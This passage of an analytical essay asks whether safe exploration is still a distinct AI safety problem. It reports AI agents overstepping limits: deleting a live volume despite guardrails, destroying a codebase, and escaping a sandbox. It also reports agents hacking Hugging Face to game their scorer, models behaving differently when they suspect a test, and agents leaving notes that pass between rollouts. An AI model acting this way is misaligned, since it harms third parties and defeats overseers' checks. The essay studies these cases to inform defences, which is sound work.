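Showing fewer prompts wouldn't be enough by itself, though, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If the first stage catches 93% of dangerous actions and a fresh reviewer then refuses 17% of those, together they stop only about 16% of all dangerous actions, far fewer than the classifier stops alone.

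The content of permission prompts may matter more than their number. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. In the study, the dangerous command appeared in the same kind of prompt as every other command. Anthropic didn't test how people respond to a rare prompt that plainly warns them what they would lose.

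Users also know what they meant by a request, while a classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. A system could therefore ask the user only about actions that are clearly dangerous and not clearly requested, and block each one until the user answers.

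Such a question has to reach a person. Crane wants services like Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete for itself, for example by text message or by having someone type the volume's name. Instructions in a prompt had not stopped the agent, and neither had the guardrails that Cursor advertises as able to stop destructive shell commands. A confirmation at Railway would apply to every deletion request it received, from any program. Crane would have realized something was wrong when asked to confirm the deletion of a live volume in the middle of a staging job.

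## Is safe exploration still a separate problem?

The confirmation that Crane wants from Railway would stop a mistaken deletion whether the agent was experimenting, cheating or confused. Backups, network controls and limited permissions also work regardless of the cause. If such general measures prevent most of the harm, safe exploration may no longer need its own place on a list of safety problems.

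### What a correct objective leaves out

Suppose an agent looks after a company's records and finds a command that might speed up its work. It estimates a 90% chance that the command will save 1,000 minutes over the coming year, and a 10% chance that it will cause damage that takes 20,000 minutes to repair. The agent's objective is exactly right, because it counts every minute saved or lost. The agent could:

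- run the command on the live records, for an expected 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = −1,100 minutes
- never run it, for 0 minutes
- spend 50 minutes testing it on a copy and use it only if it works, for 0.9 × 1,000 − 50 = 850 minutes.

A correct objective ranks these options, but someone still has to provide the copy. Without it, the agent must either risk running the command or give up a probable saving. Remedies for the other problems don't help much. A supervisor who knows no more about the command than the agent does can't judge whether it is safe, and a detector for distribution shift can only flag it as unfamiliar. The agent needs a low-risk way to learn what the command does, such as a copy, a demonstration or a manual.

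Amodei and colleagues wanted to prevent exploratory actions whose consequences "outweigh the long-term value of exploration". The best reason to keep safe exploration separate is that none of their other four problems involves that trade-off. The red-button theorem has the same structure, since its agent comes to ruin despite a correct reward.

Reinforcement learning researchers still use the term "safe exploration". *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) cites at least four earlier papers with the term in their titles.

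### How the problem divides up

Suppose an agent in RL training can't reach a file it needs, so it gets out through a gap in its sandbox and downloads the file from another company's server. If the grader rewards the result, the fault looks like reward hacking. If nobody notices for a week, it looks like a failure of oversight. If the agent thought the server was part of the exercise because earlier exercises had contained fake servers, it looks like distribution shift. The gap itself is a security flaw, which isn't among the paper's five problems. A developer could assign each fault to a different team without treating any of them as an exploration problem.

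AI companies responded to the incidents of 2026 in much this way, fixing networks, monitoring and training environments separately. The division also suits language models because their training text already describes most of the dangers that a robot in 2016 would have had to discover.

Even with an accurate reward, an attentive supervisor and a secure network, the agent with the company's records still has to decide whether to try the command on live data. Safe exploration is therefore still a separate problem for language-model agents, though a smaller one than it was for robots.

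### Exploring for the wrong goal

Soon after Safety Gym's release, Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued that safe exploration involves more than keeping agents out of traps in their environment. In epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent sometimes moves at random. If its policy is otherwise safe, the designer only has to make the environment safe enough for the random moves, which Hubinger regards as ordinary engineering. But when an agent learns how to explore, the same network explores and pursues the task, so the designer can't check the two separately.

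A capable agent explores because information helps it reach its goal, but this exploration does nothing to correct the goal. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The agent may learn to look for green arrows instead. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it will then search efficiently for the arrow. It has no reason to visit both the arrow and the end of the maze to find out which one its designers wanted, so it could avoid every trap in the maze and still pursue the wrong goal.

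Hubinger therefore wanted agents to look for information that would help people correct the agents' goals. He treated this as one form of corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it. This form requires more than not resisting correction.

Language-model training has a version of the maze problem. Suppose a model avoids a forbidden shortcut in two rollouts, in one because it is following the rule and in the other because it suspects a test. If it finishes the task equally well in both, GRPO gives them the same advantage. Training explores different reasons for acting as well as different actions, but the reward depends only on the actions.

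### Within an episode and across episodes

Another researcher replied that Hubinger had treated two kinds of exploration as one. Exploration across episodes sends the agent to different places in different episodes to find out where the reward is. Engineers design it, for example by adding random moves, and the agent doesn't weigh the value of what it learns. Exploration within an episode is the policy's own search for information about its present situation. For example, after training on games with varied settings, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, would check how much health the monster Roshan had in the current game.

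Ordinary training encourages exploration only if it helps within the same episode. Suppose a self-driving car receives its reward at the end of each trip. Slowing down to read a sign can improve that trip, so training reinforces it. Braking late to learn how well the brakes work may cause a crash on the current trip, and what the car learns helps only on later ones. The reward for one trip doesn't include benefits to later trips, so a designer who wants such experiments has to add an incentive for them.

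Hubinger accepted the distinction and proposed redefining safe exploration as better exploration across episodes. He thought the usual definition, avoiding accidental mistakes, was unclear because it depends on the standard used to decide what counts as an accident. If the standard is the designer's intent, any unintended failure is an accident, and safe exploration covers most of AI safety. If it is the agent's own goal, avoiding accidents is just competence. If it is the training reward, every failure in a new situation is an accident, so safe exploration becomes the general problem of applying what an agent has learned to new situations.

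Hubinger's critic answered that the designer's standard works well enough for present systems. An engineer who wants to train a car without any collisions knows what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide the training through shields or human supervisors. The critic knew of no method that improved exploration by the agent's standard instead of the engineer's, though he agreed that the usual definition would not make sense for powerful AI systems. He also asked for an example that would count as better exploration across episodes but not as avoiding an accidental mistake. Hubinger didn't offer one because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear enough meaning.

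They also disagreed about what constrained RL does. The critic pointed out that Safety Gym counts violations throughout training, so it already measures exploration across episodes. Hubinger regarded the constraints as part of the objective. On that view, much of constrained RL is a way to write better objectives, and only part of it concerns safe exploration.

Another participant proposed treating all the episodes as one long decision problem and judging the learner by its regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If an ordinary mistake loses 1 point and a crash loses 1,000,000, a learner that crashes once does worse than one that makes 999,999 ordinary mistakes. A learner with low regret would then have to be safe, and safe exploration would be part of learning well. This proposal defines success but doesn't explain how to achieve it, and it requires someone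 to set the penalty for a crash.

Someone who had worked on Safety Gym expected the boundaries between episodes to fade, because people learn without them. In meta-reinforcement learning, for example, an agent trains on whole series of episodes and can learn to use the early ones for experiments. OpenAI's agents crossed these boundaries by accident in May 2026, when they left notes in a shared service for agents in other rollouts to read. Without boundaries, it would still matter whether training itself rewards exploration or a designer has added it.

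Hubinger was right that avoiding traps is not enough, since an agent can recognise harm and cause it anyway, as happened at Hugging Face. But his critic had a good reason to want separate names for the two problems, because they need different solutions. Better information helps an agent that doesn't know what a command will do, but one that explores in pursuit of a bad goal needs a different goal.

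### Is the designer's intention the right standard?

Raji and Dobbe object to the 2016 paper's whole classification. They use real cases to re-examine safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, and conclude that the designer's intention is too narrow a standard for judging accidents.

In discussing safe exploration, they compare the Uber crash with a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, about six weeks before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. The Tesla failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and its driver could have overridden it but didn't. By their account, federal investigators blamed overreliance on automation and found that the car's driver monitoring did not keep him engaged. In both crashes, a safety feature existed but failed because of how people used it.

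Raji and Dobbe's main example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that exposed subscribers' private viewing records and led to a class action. Netflix stood to gain while its subscribers bore the risk, so the data release could do harm even if it achieved what the company wanted. They add harms that come from building a system, such as collecting millions of face images to train facial recognition, or paying people badly to label disturbing material.

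Raji and Dobbe discuss IBM's Watson under scalable oversight. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years trying to turn it into an adviser on cancer treatment. Privacy law kept Watson from being trained on patient records, so it was trained on official guidelines and published studies. In 2018 the lung cancer guidelines changed because of a new drug, based on a trial of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The example shows how a substitute for the real objective can fail. Raji and Dobbe suggest that it also explains why the project closed, but it can't, because the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017, before the guidelines changed.

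They argue that designers shouldn't decide alone what counts as safe, because designers may knowingly accept harm to other people. They want the people affected to have a say and a real chance to object. They also want researchers to derive safety problems from actual accidents and to study mistakes in building and maintaining systems.

A defender of the technical list can answer that Amodei and colleagues never claimed it covered everything. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but were discussing another class of problem. They also considered people other than the designer. In their section on side effects, the real aim is to avoid harming anyone's interests, and a side effect everybody likes needs no prevention.

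The better reason to treat safe exploration as a separate problem is that it needs a different remedy. Uber's managers can act on a finding of "inadequate safety culture", but engineers at even a conscientious company would still need to know how a car can learn about pedestrians without endangering them.

That answer justifies using the list to guide research, but it doesn't show that the list explains why accidents happen. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff saw an alert about a suspicious evaluation and let the evaluation continue. Raji and Dobbe's approach explains that decision better than any of the five problems.

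### Where safe exploration went in later lists

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later helped revise its list of problems. The revised list, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021), has four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

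None of the section headings in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) mentions safe exploration. The topic appears mostly in one sentence under alignment, which suggests teaching systems to abide by constraints, "be less brazen, and act cautiously", and cites the Safety Gym paper and *Trial without Error*. "Concrete Problems" treated safe exploration as a problem for agents with a correct objective, but here two of the best-known papers on it are cited in a discussion of faulty objectives. That placement is close to Hubinger's view that constraints belong to the objective. Other parts of the old problem are under different headings. For example, the monitoring section proposes detectors that switch a system to a fail-safe policy when something unusual happens, much like the trusted fallback in "Concrete Problems".

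Hendrycks and colleagues say they concentrate on unsolved problems, but they don't explain why safe exploration no longer has its own heading. They are very unlikely to have thought it was solved, since agents in Safety Gym had taken vast numbers of unsafe steps two years earlier. A more likely reason is that large pretrained models had changed which problems seemed urgent. The new problems they highlight include unexpected abilities in such models.

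*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad agenda. It came from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and arranges research by stage: assessing risks, developing a system, controlling it after deployment, and preparing society for failures. Safe exploration has no heading in the table of contents, but scalable oversight and reward hacking are still named topics.

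| Problem in 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Unintended consequences, under alignment | Specifying what a system should do |
| Reward hacking | Proxy gaming, under alignment | Specifying what a system should do; also a problem for evaluations |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; parts under proxy gaming and honest outputs | A named topic under control |
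| Distribution shift | Rare and extreme events, under robustness | Robustness testing |
| Safe exploration | Constraints and caution, under alignment | Sandboxing, safer agents and monitoring |

Bengio and colleagues recommend sandboxes so that agents' mistakes "stay contained". As an example, they describe an agent that took irreversible action in July 2025, causing the loss of a codebase. This is apparently the Replit incident, though other accounts describe the loss of a database. They also propose using an AI system that takes no actions of its own to estimate whether an agent's next action would break its safety rules, and to block the action if so. This is the same role as that of the person who stopped dangerous moves in Atari games.

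The change is partly due to their scope, which covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, for which safe exploration has always been easiest to define. But the arrangement by stage makes some cases hard to place. The agenda describes development methods as applying before deployment and control as applying after it. An agent that damages another company's systems during training doesn't fit either description well, even though the agenda also covers secure testing and companies' internal use of AI. A heading for harm done during learning would give such cases an obvious place.

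### Classifying the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack, in which agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face to learn how their scorer worked, is a useful test of the 2016 list. Each of the five problems helps explain the attack.

| Problem | Cause of the attack | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The score counted completed tasks and ignored damage to outsiders | Penalise effects outside the task |
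| Reward hacking | The agents wanted to fool a check that they expected | Build a scorer that they can't fool, and remove impossible tasks |
| Scalable oversight | The agents produced far more activity than staff could read | Add automatic monitors that can stop a run |
| Safe exploration | The agents used a harmful action to get information | Provide the information safely, or confine the search |
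| Distribution shift | Habits from training carried over into a test with a route to the internet | Train under more varied conditions, and stop when the situation is unfamiliar |

Distribution shift fits this case worst, because the agents knew that the attack was out of bounds. Penalizing side effects in the score during the evaluation would have changed nothing, because the models weren't learning then. OpenAI would have had to apply the penalty in earlier training or use a second system to block harmful actions as they came up.

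The same fix can address more than one safety problem. Closing the agents' route to the internet is a remedy for unsafe exploration because it confines their search. It also limits side effects by keeping the agents out of positions where they could easily do damage, an approach Amodei and colleagues suggested. In their example, a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. A security engineer would close the same route without thinking in terms of either problem. Automatic monitoring is a form of oversight, but it also makes exploration safer by checking risky actions as a person would.

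The choice of label still affects which fixes come to mind. OpenAI could have told the agents in their instructions that the scorer would not check how they obtained their answers. This is like learning about tigers from a book instead of buying one, and it follows more naturally from safe exploration than from the other labels. If the agents had believed it, they would have lost their main reason to attack. But they would also have known that they could submit answers they hadn't earned, so the reward hacking would have remained.

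Under a strict reading of the 2016 scheme, the attack would not be a safe exploration problem, because the objective was faulty. The scorer did not penalize harm to outsiders and accepted unearned answers, so the attack would count as a side effect or as reward hacking. Yet telling the agents how the scorer worked might have prevented the attack without changing the objective.
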